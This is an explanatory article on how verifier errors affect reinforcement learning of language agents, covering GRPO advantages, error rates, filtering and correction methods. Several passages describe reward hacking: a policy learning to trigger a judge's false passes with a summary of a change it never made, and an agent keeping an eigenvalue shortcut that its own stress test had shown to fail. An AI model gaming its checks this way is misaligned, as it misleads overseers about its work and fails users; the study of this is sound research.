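# Verifier reliability in reinforcement learning for language agents: repeated rollouts, LLM judges and the cost of accurate grading

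## What is a verifier, and how does its verdict train an agent?

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling programs, editing files or writing to a customer. After each action, it reads what comes back and chooses its next step. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader called the verifier scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier can be a program that runs tests, a query that compares a database with the result the customer wanted, or a second language model that reads what the agent did and returns a verdict.

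The method needs no worked solutions from people, which is much of its appeal. Without them, the agent learns about success only through the verifier. If the verifier passes a failed attempt, the algorithm reinforces that attempt exactly as it would a real success.

The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the agent's actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, and a trajectory is the record of the observations, actions and final answer from that attempt.

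### From instruction to weight update

Suppose an airline customer with a basic-economy ticket wants a different flight. The agent has tools to look up and change reservations, and it must follow the airline's written policy. The policy forbids flight changes on basic-economy tickets, so the agent should upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. Tasks like this come from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark whose airline domain has agents book, modify or cancel reservations under rules about payment, baggage and changes. Its successor, τ²-bench, keeps the airline domain.

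In training, the policy receives this instruction several times, each time with a fresh copy of the database. The rollouts of one task form a group, and they differ because the model samples its words at random. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained tool-using agents on simulated applications in this way. Each training step ran 16 rollouts for each of 64 tasks, using 1,024 separate environments at once, with at most 20 turns per rollout. A completed task earned a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0, while a badly formed tool call ended the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.

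The rewards then become advantages, which set how strongly the algorithm reinforces each rollout. The usual recipe is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with its siblings. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

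$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the verifier passes one of eight rollouts of the booking task, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero.

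The rarer a verdict is among the attempts at a task, the larger the advantage it produces, whether positive or negative. With four passes out of eight, every pass gets +1 and every failure −1. With seven passes, the lone failure gets −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest advantages to tasks that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures also depend on how the standard deviation is computed. With one pass out of eight, software that uses seven in the denominator instead of eight gives the pass +2.47 and each failure −0.35.

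If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. Some variants of GRPO discard these groups, and the variant Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

In the last step, the weight update, the algorithm makes every token the agent wrote in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. It skips the text that the tools returned and limits how far a single update can move the policy. In the basic recipe, all of the agent's tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the greeting, the reservation look-up, the upgrade and the closing message of the passing rollout all get +2.65, as do any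 useless or wrong steps. *VICT* (2026) still takes its signal from the verifier but tries to assign credit more finely, by splitting a programmatic verifier into separate conditions and tracing each one to the action that satisfied it.

### What each kind of verifier can see

The benchmark's own grader for the booking task is a program, a kind of verifier called an executable check. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the rule in τ-bench. When the conversation ends, hashes (short fingerprints) of the tables the agent could alter must match those of a reference state, and the agent's messages must include all the required information. In the τ²-bench version that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses, the reference state comes from replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database.

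This check catches a change to the wrong flight or passenger, whatever the agent claims in its closing message, but it doesn't see the steps the agent took. For example, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) lists skipping the required confirmation before a paid change as a typical mistake in the airline domain, and that mistake leaves no trace in the reservation. The booking system doesn't enforce all the rules either. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the benchmark's policy document states twice that the booking interface does not check its own cancellation rules. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), which generates new variants of these tasks, had to add checks for basic-economy restrictions, flights already flown, passenger limits and baggage rules. So an agent that violates the policy by changing the flight before upgrading the cabin could end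 with the same database as an agent that follows the policy, and receive the same reward.

Executable checks can also reject correct work. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to create a routine. The database looked identical before and after, so a strict comparison would have marked the attempt as failed, but the trajectory showed that the request had succeeded without needing to change anything.

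A single-pass judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and returns a verdict in one call. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the conventional form as a function from a task prompt and a trajectory to a score between 1 and some maximum. On the booking task, such a judge can detect that the agent never asked for confirmation, or that it took the steps in the wrong order, if the judge's prompt includes the policy. It has access only to the database contents that the tools printed during the conversation.

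The trajectory may not be enough for a judge to catch a failure. In another case from Wang and colleagues, a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call returned success, but the user's original event never changed. The booking equivalent is an agent that changes the wrong one of a customer's two reservations. The trajectory contains evidence of the mistake, but only in one identifier among many. Wang and colleagues offer this as a case in which a judge could be fooled, not as a measurement of how often judges are.

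To fix this, they gave the judge evidence extracted by code. For each task, a generated Python function compares the database before and after the rollout and lists the changed records next to the expected outcome. The judge, GPT-5 in their training runs, reads this list together with the trajectory. For the booking, the list would show that the intended reservation is unchanged and another one has a new flight, and the judge could still check the conversation for a missing confirmation. In the routine task, the trajectory let the judge overrule the misleading comparison. The method has two weaknesses. The code is also written by a language model and reports only what that model included in the queries, and the judge that gives the final verdict still reads the agent's own account.

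An investigating judge gathers its own evidence over several steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ProRe, which breaks the evaluation into small probing tasks and carries them out in the live environment. To check the booking, it would open the reservation after the agent has finished, and perhaps the payment record too.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "record" evidence, which comes from the tool calls in the trajectory, and "world" evidence, which comes from inspecting what the agent delivered. The system abstains if only record evidence supports the final outcome. One component writes the acceptance conditions from the task and some information about the starting state, without access to the agent's account, so that the agent cannot narrow the goal to what it managed to do.

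The investigating judge can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues tested theirs by having it choose among five finished attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It missed six times. In two cases, it read a clause too literally and rejected the only passing attempt. In two others, it based its conditions on the state the agent had left behind, and in the last two, its sandbox could not run the checks. Using the judge alongside a working agent also increased the running time about tenfold. Sun and colleagues did not test it as a training reward.

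### Error rates, and the difference between steady and right

A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed rollouts that it passes, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it fails. Its precision is the share of passed rollouts that succeeded, which also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts succeed, a verifier with an FPR and an FNR of 10% each passes 90 successes and 90 failures, so its precision is 50%. If 500 succeed, the same verifier passes 450 successes and 50 failures, so its precision is 90%. A precision figure measured on a strong model therefore does not apply to a weak one early in training.

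All three numbers require a reference label, the verdict that the measurement treats as true, and choosing it requires deciding what the task is. *AppSci-Bench* has a language model score policy compliance on the airline tasks but gives that score zero weight in the reward, much as the original benchmark does. Passing an agent that skips the confirmation is correct if success means the right final state and the right information, but it is a false positive if success means serving the customer as the policy demands.

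Accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with the reference label. Consistency is whether the same judge gives the same trajectory the same verdict each time. A common measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of trajectories that receive differing verdicts when the judge grades them several times. A perfectly consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that passes everything has a flip rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%.

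A judge can easily be made consistent without being accurate. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) got almost deterministic verdicts by running its judge on fixed hardware with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. It then had two judges from other model families regrade part of the outputs, because a deterministic judge can still make the same mistake every time.

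### Why a good ranking tool can be a poor reward

An imperfect verifier is often good enough for comparing finished models. Suppose one model really succeeds on 30% of tasks and another on 50%, and the verifier again has an FPR and an FNR of 10%. The measured pass rates are 34% and 50%, so the gap shrinks but the better model still comes out ahead. With enough tasks, the ranking is reliable as long as the verifier's error rates are the same for both models. When a verifier is used to pick the best of several attempts, misjudging the third-best attempt does no harm if the top choice is right. In GRPO, every mistake matters, because each verdict enters the group's mean and standard deviation and so shifts the advantage of every rollout in the group.

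The deeper difference is that training changes a model's outputs, while evaluation leaves them fixed. An evaluation encounters the verifier's errors only as often as the model's outputs happen to trigger them, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever the verifier rewards. Gupta and Joshi draw on an idealized analysis of GRPO, which shows that the algorithm raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. The proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so "success" here means passing the verifier, false positives included.

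A single-pass judge might tend to pass booking conversations that end with a detailed summary of the change, even if the agent never made it. If finished models rarely write such summaries without doing the work, this fault will barely show up in an audit of the judge. In training, however, the first rollout to include the summary without making the change receives +2.65 on every token if the other seven rollouts for that task fail. The judge's mistake is an exploitable error, meaning a false positive triggered by something the policy can learn to produce. If the policy learns to produce it, the result is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. The policy cannot learn to exploit false positives that occur at random.

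This can happen with programs as well as judges. Hu and colleagues define verifiable rewards as signals computed from observable evidence of the task, and say they do not assume that these signals are complete or impossible to game. Sun and colleagues found an example on Terminal-Bench, in a task that asked for a fast routine to compute the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of small matrices. The agent added a shortcut for the 2 × 2 case. The benchmark's correctness tests reset the random seed, so they repeatedly tested the same matrix for each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. The solution got full reward. The investigating judge tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the shortcut gives a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The code works on ordinary matrices, so it may be closer to a bug that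 the tests missed, although one of the agent's own stress tests had already reported a failure of this kind and the agent left the shortcut in. The label makes little difference for training, because a reward of 1 would reinforce the shortcut either way.

A verifier's measured error rates can therefore become outdated during training. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be adequate to supervise the current policy, and tried retraining its learned reward model on the policy's new outputs mixed with 10% of older data. Most published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suspect that these measurements understate how often a policy in training finds false positives it can exploit, though they add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

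## Why do small grading errors matter more when each task is attempted many times?

How much harm a false positive rate of 5% does depends on how many failures there are to grade. Let p be the policy's success rate on a task. Out of all its rollouts, a share p(1 − FNR) succeed and pass, while a share (1 − p)FPR fail and pass anyway. Precision is the share of passes that are real successes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

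With both error rates at 5%, the same verifier gives very different results on easy and hard tasks:

| Success rate p | Successes passed, per 10,000 rollouts | Failures passed, per 10,000 rollouts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A pass is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers most want the policy to learn. On these tasks, reducing false positives helps far more than reducing false negatives. At p = 1%, removing every false negative would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. On easy tasks, rejections become unreliable. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time, half of the rollouts that this verifier rejects are successes.

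The p in the formula applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks can hide the hard ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, which would give a precision of 88% at these error rates. But the model almost never solves 44 of those problems, and on them nearly every answer the grader passed would be wrong.

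### One false pass among failures

Suppose all eight rollouts of a task fail, so that correct verdicts would teach the policy nothing. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of G failures is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^{G}$$

At an FPR of 5%, that is 34% for eight rollouts and 56% for sixteen. Even at 1%, it is 8% and 15%.

Most of these groups of eight contain exactly one false pass. Under the GRPO formula, a lone pass has an advantage of √(G − 1), the most that any pass can get in a group of that size. This maximum rises from +2.65 for eight rollouts to +3.87 for sixteen, so a lone false pass has more influence in a larger group, which is also more likely to contain a false pass. The algorithm cannot distinguish a false pass from a real success on a hard task, and false passes can easily be more common. At p = 1%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a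 real success and 33% contain a false pass.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the size of the reward. If the judge used by Wang and colleagues wrongly gives one rollout in a group of sixteen the 0.1 reward for partial completion and the other fifteen get 0, that rollout's advantage is +3.87, the same as if it alone had received the reward for a full pass.

Errors can also split a group of successes. With an FNR of 5%, the verifier wrongly rejects at least one rollout in 34% of groups of eight successes. A lone rejected rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and its siblings get +0.38 each, so the update pushes hardest against a correct rollout. The siblings' positive advantages still reinforce correct work, whereas in a group of failures split by an error, the only positive advantage goes to a failure.

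Even small error rates produce many wrong verdicts over a training run. Wang and colleagues trained for 96 steps with 1,024 verdicts per step, or about 98,000 in total. If both error rates were 5% (an illustration, not a measurement of their judge), about 4,900 of those verdicts would be wrong, or 51 per step. If the policy had no chance of solving 16 of the 64 tasks in a step, false passes would give about nine of those 16 tasks a mix of passing and failing verdicts.

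### What happens when trainers discard uniform groups

The most common way to filter out groups with identical rewards is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced as part of an open training system. The trainer keeps sampling tasks, dropping those whose rollouts all pass or all fail, until the batch is full. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same rule to search agents.

The filter uses the verifier's verdicts rather than the true outcomes. If all eight attempts in a group fail, it drops the group when the verifier grades them all correctly, but keeps it when the verifier passes one by mistake.

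Dropping uniform groups without replacing them should change little, because their advantages were zero anyway. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and found no consistent effect over 20 steps and two seeds. Refilling the batch does matter, because it brings in more groups of failures split by a false pass. For example, suppose a batch has 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, the policy has no chance on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, and the grader's error rates are 5%. Without a filter, about 43 groups produce a gradient, and 11 of them are groups of failures split by a false pass. If the trainer refills the batch with new tasks of the same kind, all 64 groups produce a gradient and about 16 of them are such groups, which is still a quarter.

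Redrawing the same task is worse. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes redrawing a task's rollouts until some pass and others fail, or until the trainer reaches a cap. If the model can't solve the task, only a false pass can produce that mix, and ten draws of eight rollouts produce one 98% of the time. With enough redraws, half of the example batch would consist of groups that are mixed only because of grading errors.

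Some methods deliberately put more weight on hard tasks. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most hard prompts, and gives them more rollouts instead. With 64 rollouts of a task the model cannot solve and a false positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false pass is 96%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard mathematics problems. This makes sense if the checker almost never passes a wrong answer, and Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based checkers in mathematics. With a less precise judge, the method would amplify the passes that are most likely to be false.

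Yu measured how grading errors affect the filter by randomly flipping verdicts on grade-school mathematics problems, with five rollouts per problem. By the end of training, the filter kept 22% of groups when no verdicts were flipped, 50% when 5% were flipped and 69% when 15% were flipped. The independence formula predicts roughly 40% and 65% for the two noisy runs. Accuracy still ended at about 75% in all three settings, although Yu ran each noisy setting only once.

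In the same study, a small length penalty in the reward split groups of failures in a different way. The shortest failed answers scored highest among failures, so a filter that used the combined score for correctness and length kept these groups because their scores differed. Accuracy fell from about 72% to 4% within 40 steps as the model's answers shrank to a few tokens. Filtering on correctness alone kept accuracy at 75%. The random flips also split groups of failures, but they didn't favour the same behaviour every time, as the length penalty did.

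Yu also found that training survived the length penalty if the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, because the differences among failures then stayed small. Skipping the division should help less against a false pass, which receives the full reward of 1. A lone pass among eight attempts still gets an advantage of +0.875, compared with +0.5 for each pass in an evenly split group.

### Errors that cluster within a task

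The calculations so far treat errors as independent. In practice, a verifier's errors often have a specific cause, such as a missing test or an answer format it cannot parse, and that cause tends to recur across rollouts of the same task.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested whether verifier errors are correlated within groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The study used 24,998 groups, sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and graded by rule-based checkers. Xin estimates the intraclass correlation at 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56), where 0 means errors within a group are unrelated and 1 means the verifier gets either all or none of a group's verdicts wrong. Under the standard correction for clustered samples, which divides the eight verdicts by 1 + 7 × 0.53, they provide as much statistical information as about 1.7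 independent verdicts. The correlation was close to zero for answers with unit labels, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

This figure probably overstates how much grading mistakes cluster. Xin warns that shared difficulty may explain part of it, because pooling easy and hard problems creates a correlation even if errors on each problem are independent. The calculation also relies on the rules' verdicts against the answer key, not on the human labels Xin collected for another part of the study, so some of the correlation may come from the model failing the same hard problem eight times. Xin did not use these verdicts for training.

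*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) gives a clearer example of errors with a shared cause. The paper's exact-match checker rejected 64% of one model's correct answers in Japanese, but only 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. Of the 308 correct Japanese answers it rejected, 307 had angle brackets around the number. Errors in grading code can be similarly concentrated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

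False positives affect fewer groups when they cluster in a few tasks. Suppose they all come from one task in ten, on which the verifier passes half of all failed rollouts. The average FPR is still 5%, and the intraclass correlation among failed rollouts is 0.47, but only about 10% of groups of eight failures contain a false pass, compared with 34% if errors were independent. (A smoother spread of error rates, with Xin's correlation of 0.53, gives 12%.) An affected group usually contains several false passes, each with a smaller advantage than a lone one would have. The total number of false passes is unchanged, however, and they recur whenever the trainer returns to the faulty tasks, so more rollouts of those tasks will not average the errors away.

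If the verifier reverses every verdict in a group where all the verdicts are the same, they still match, so the advantages also stay at zero. This may be why, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Wang and colleagues' training logs allow a rough check on false passes for agents, assuming the researchers count a task as solved when the judge passes it. They trained on 3,315 tasks, so 96 steps amount to about 30 rollouts per task. If each failed rollout had an independent 5% chance of passing, even a policy that never succeeded would pass at least once on about 77% of the tasks. Their smallest model did so on only 73%, including its real successes. False passes must therefore have been rarer than 5% or concentrated on fewer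 tasks, but we can't tell which from the logs. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

### The limit on resampling until something passes

Precision also limits a simpler use of repeated attempts, in which a system generates answers until the verifier accepts one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, an early paper on this limit, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated that no amount of computing can raise the accuracy of the accepted answers above the verifier's precision. They tested models on two sets of short programming problems, accepting programs that passed the original unit tests and then checking them against much larger test suites. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. Tasks with poor tests accounted for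 most of the effect.

Iyengar later derived an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. If s is the share of attempts that pass, the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is

$$\text{precision} \times \left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

With p = 5% and error rates of 5%, s is 9.5% and the ceiling is 50%. Eight attempts give a 28% chance of a correct submission, and 64 attempts raise that to just under 50%, even though there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 is correct.

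When tasks vary in difficulty, answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct than those accepted early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because most easy tasks already have an accepted answer by then. In their experiments, when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

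The ceiling holds for a fixed model, but training can raise the success rate p, which raises precision. Training may also change the false positive rate (FPR). On three code benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests pass a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model wrote the programs. Precision can still rise if p increases enough. For a verifier with no false negatives, it rises from 81% to 95% if p goes from 30% to 80% while the FPR doubles from 10% to 20%.

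## What happens to training when the errors are random?

If 1% of an agent's attempts succeed and the verifier misgrades 5% of successes and 5% of failures, about five in six of the attempts it passes are failures. Training can still improve the policy if the errors are random, because any given success is then 19 times as likely to pass as any given failure.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the rollout actually succeeded. A judge with random errors might pass 5% of failed flight bookings, whatever went wrong. A judge that passes failed bookings mostly when the response ends with a long summary makes systematic errors, because its mistakes depend on something in the response. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from an experiment by Egashira and colleagues and use it to explain why studies of faulty verifiers seem to disagree.

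### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a rejection 0. A real success then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a failure earns FPR. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one with error rates of 5% has a J of 0.9. A coin flip has a J of 0, as does a verifier that passes everything.

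GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between successes and failures affects the average update. Random errors multiply that difference by J but don't change its direction. A single false pass reinforces a failure, but random errors don't favour one kind of failure over another, so these effects cancel out over many groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect. On a task that the policy solves half the time, equal error rates leave the pass rate at 50%, so the average gap in advantage between a success and a failure shrinks to exactly J times its original size. On a hard task, false passes make the rewards more varied, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation and the gap shrinks further. With a success rate of 5%, error rates of 25% and groups of eight, J is 0.5, but the gap falls from 2.47 to 1.00, which is 40% of its original size.

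Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a prediction for a whole training run. They treat each task as a choice between good and bad responses. If p is the success rate, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, p changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J decides what happens:

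- If J is positive, the success rate rises toward 100%, however noisy the verifier is. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.
- If J is zero, successes and failures earn the same on average. Individual updates still move the policy, but in no consistent direction.
- If J is negative, failures earn more than successes, and training drives the success rate toward zero.

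The title of the paper refers to the first case, in which errors change the rate of learning but not its fate.

The prediction assumes that the errors are random and that the policy already succeeds occasionally. At p = 0, an algorithm that reweights existing behaviour has nothing to strengthen. The prediction also assumes that learning on one task doesn't affect another. The equation describes the average of many small updates, but real groups are finite and add fluctuations that shrink with the square root of the group size. The error rates may change during training, but the sign of J then gives only the current direction of learning.

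Another assumption is that nothing pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Many trainers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs diverge from the original model's. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the success rate settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward, so the policy stops closer to where it began. With a KL penalty, random errors therefore lower the final success rate as well as slowing progress.

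### Experiments with deliberately wrong verdicts

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. Training used groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They ran each setting with five random seeds and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

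| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The three regimes appear where the theory predicts. The run with negative J collapsed surprisingly fast given that J was only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit. The software gave those answers zero reward, which would have added false negatives and pushed J down further.

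The experiment can't confirm that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. All the runs with positive J were still less accurate than the clean run when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, which suggests that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. The division by the standard deviation offers an explanation. On a task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, in groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between a success and a failure is about 25% larger with the false negatives than with the false positives. The order reverses once the success rate passes 50%, so the extra harm from false positives should be greatest on hard tasks. Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their finding that the remaining errors disappear faster late in training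 if the verifier has no false negatives, but that would favour the run with false positives, which did worse.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how the errors are arranged. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, with 16 rollouts per group and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result in a group with a fixed probability, independently each time the problem came up.

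The model tolerated a lot of this noise. Late in training, it averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems without noise. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within one point of that. The confidence interval for the difference at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be somewhat larger. At 30%, the average was two points lower than without noise, and above 30% performance dropped sharply. The best score in each run averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The score at 50% was still above the untrained model's 0.487 because Plesner and colleagues never reversed the penalty for failing to supply a code block, so the model could learn to format its answers even when the test results carried no information.

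In the experiment mentioned earlier, reversing individual rollouts did more damage than reversing whole groups. The best score fell to 0.864 with 10% of rollouts reversed, compared with 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed, although J is 0.8 in both cases. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so the average update is exactly 0.8 (1 − 2 × 0.1) of the clean one. Separate errors may leave the average signal pointing the right way, but they assign different rewards within groups where every rollout failed, which makes individual updates far noisier. The comparison used six seeds for group reversals and two for individual ones, though a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

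Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, they made one random decision about whether to introduce false positives and another about false negatives. If only one kind occurs, all the rewards in the group become equal and the model learns nothing from it. If both occur, the rewards are reversed. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the distribution of advantages.

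Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing the unit tests with language-model judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. Random errors with a positive J should not cause such a decline. The decline is consistent with the policy learning to trigger the judge's errors, but the study did not establish the cause and included only one training run with each judge.

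In other studies, tolerance to random errors varied from model to model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained models with PPO while reversing the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and in theory learning should only slow down. According to the same survey, El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

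A result with random rewards gives another reason to distrust evidence from a single model. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should have produced no gain. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of updates, amplifies the model's existing habit of code-like reasoning. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark: given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that strong models of any family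 improve in this way. The dispute is unresolved, but a Qwen model that improves under a noisy verifier may not have learned from the verifier at all, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

All of these experiments used mathematics, short programs or multiple-choice science questions. The formula for J treats a complete rollout as one choice, so it also applies to an agent's trajectory if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how verifier errors affect the training of agents.

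### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, the trainer can try to undo their effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to do this.

The backward correction works out what the reward would have been, on average, with a perfect verifier. It replaces each observed reward r with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}$$

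With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a rejection. A real success passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A failure passes 10% of the time and averages 0. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and because it divides by J, a poor verifier produces large and erratic rewards.

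The forward correction sets the weight of each rollout in the update and leaves the reward unchanged. A pass gets a weight of FNR (+0.2 in the example) and a rejection gets FNR − 1 (−0.8). A real success has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero, while a failure averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7. So the algorithm learns by making failures less likely, which makes successes more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The correction needs only the false negative rate and doesn't divide by J.

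Neither correction has any effect if the trainer applies it to the rewards before the usual GRPO normalization. Both are linear changes to a reward of 0 or 1, so subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels them. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalized advantages.

Researchers can estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognize correct answers that such checkers miss. If the checker passes 100 answers and TinyV overturns two rejections in a 10% sample, there are probably about 20 false negatives, which gives a rate of 20/120, or 17%. The estimate assumes that all the answers the checker passes are correct and that TinyV is right when it overturns a rejection.

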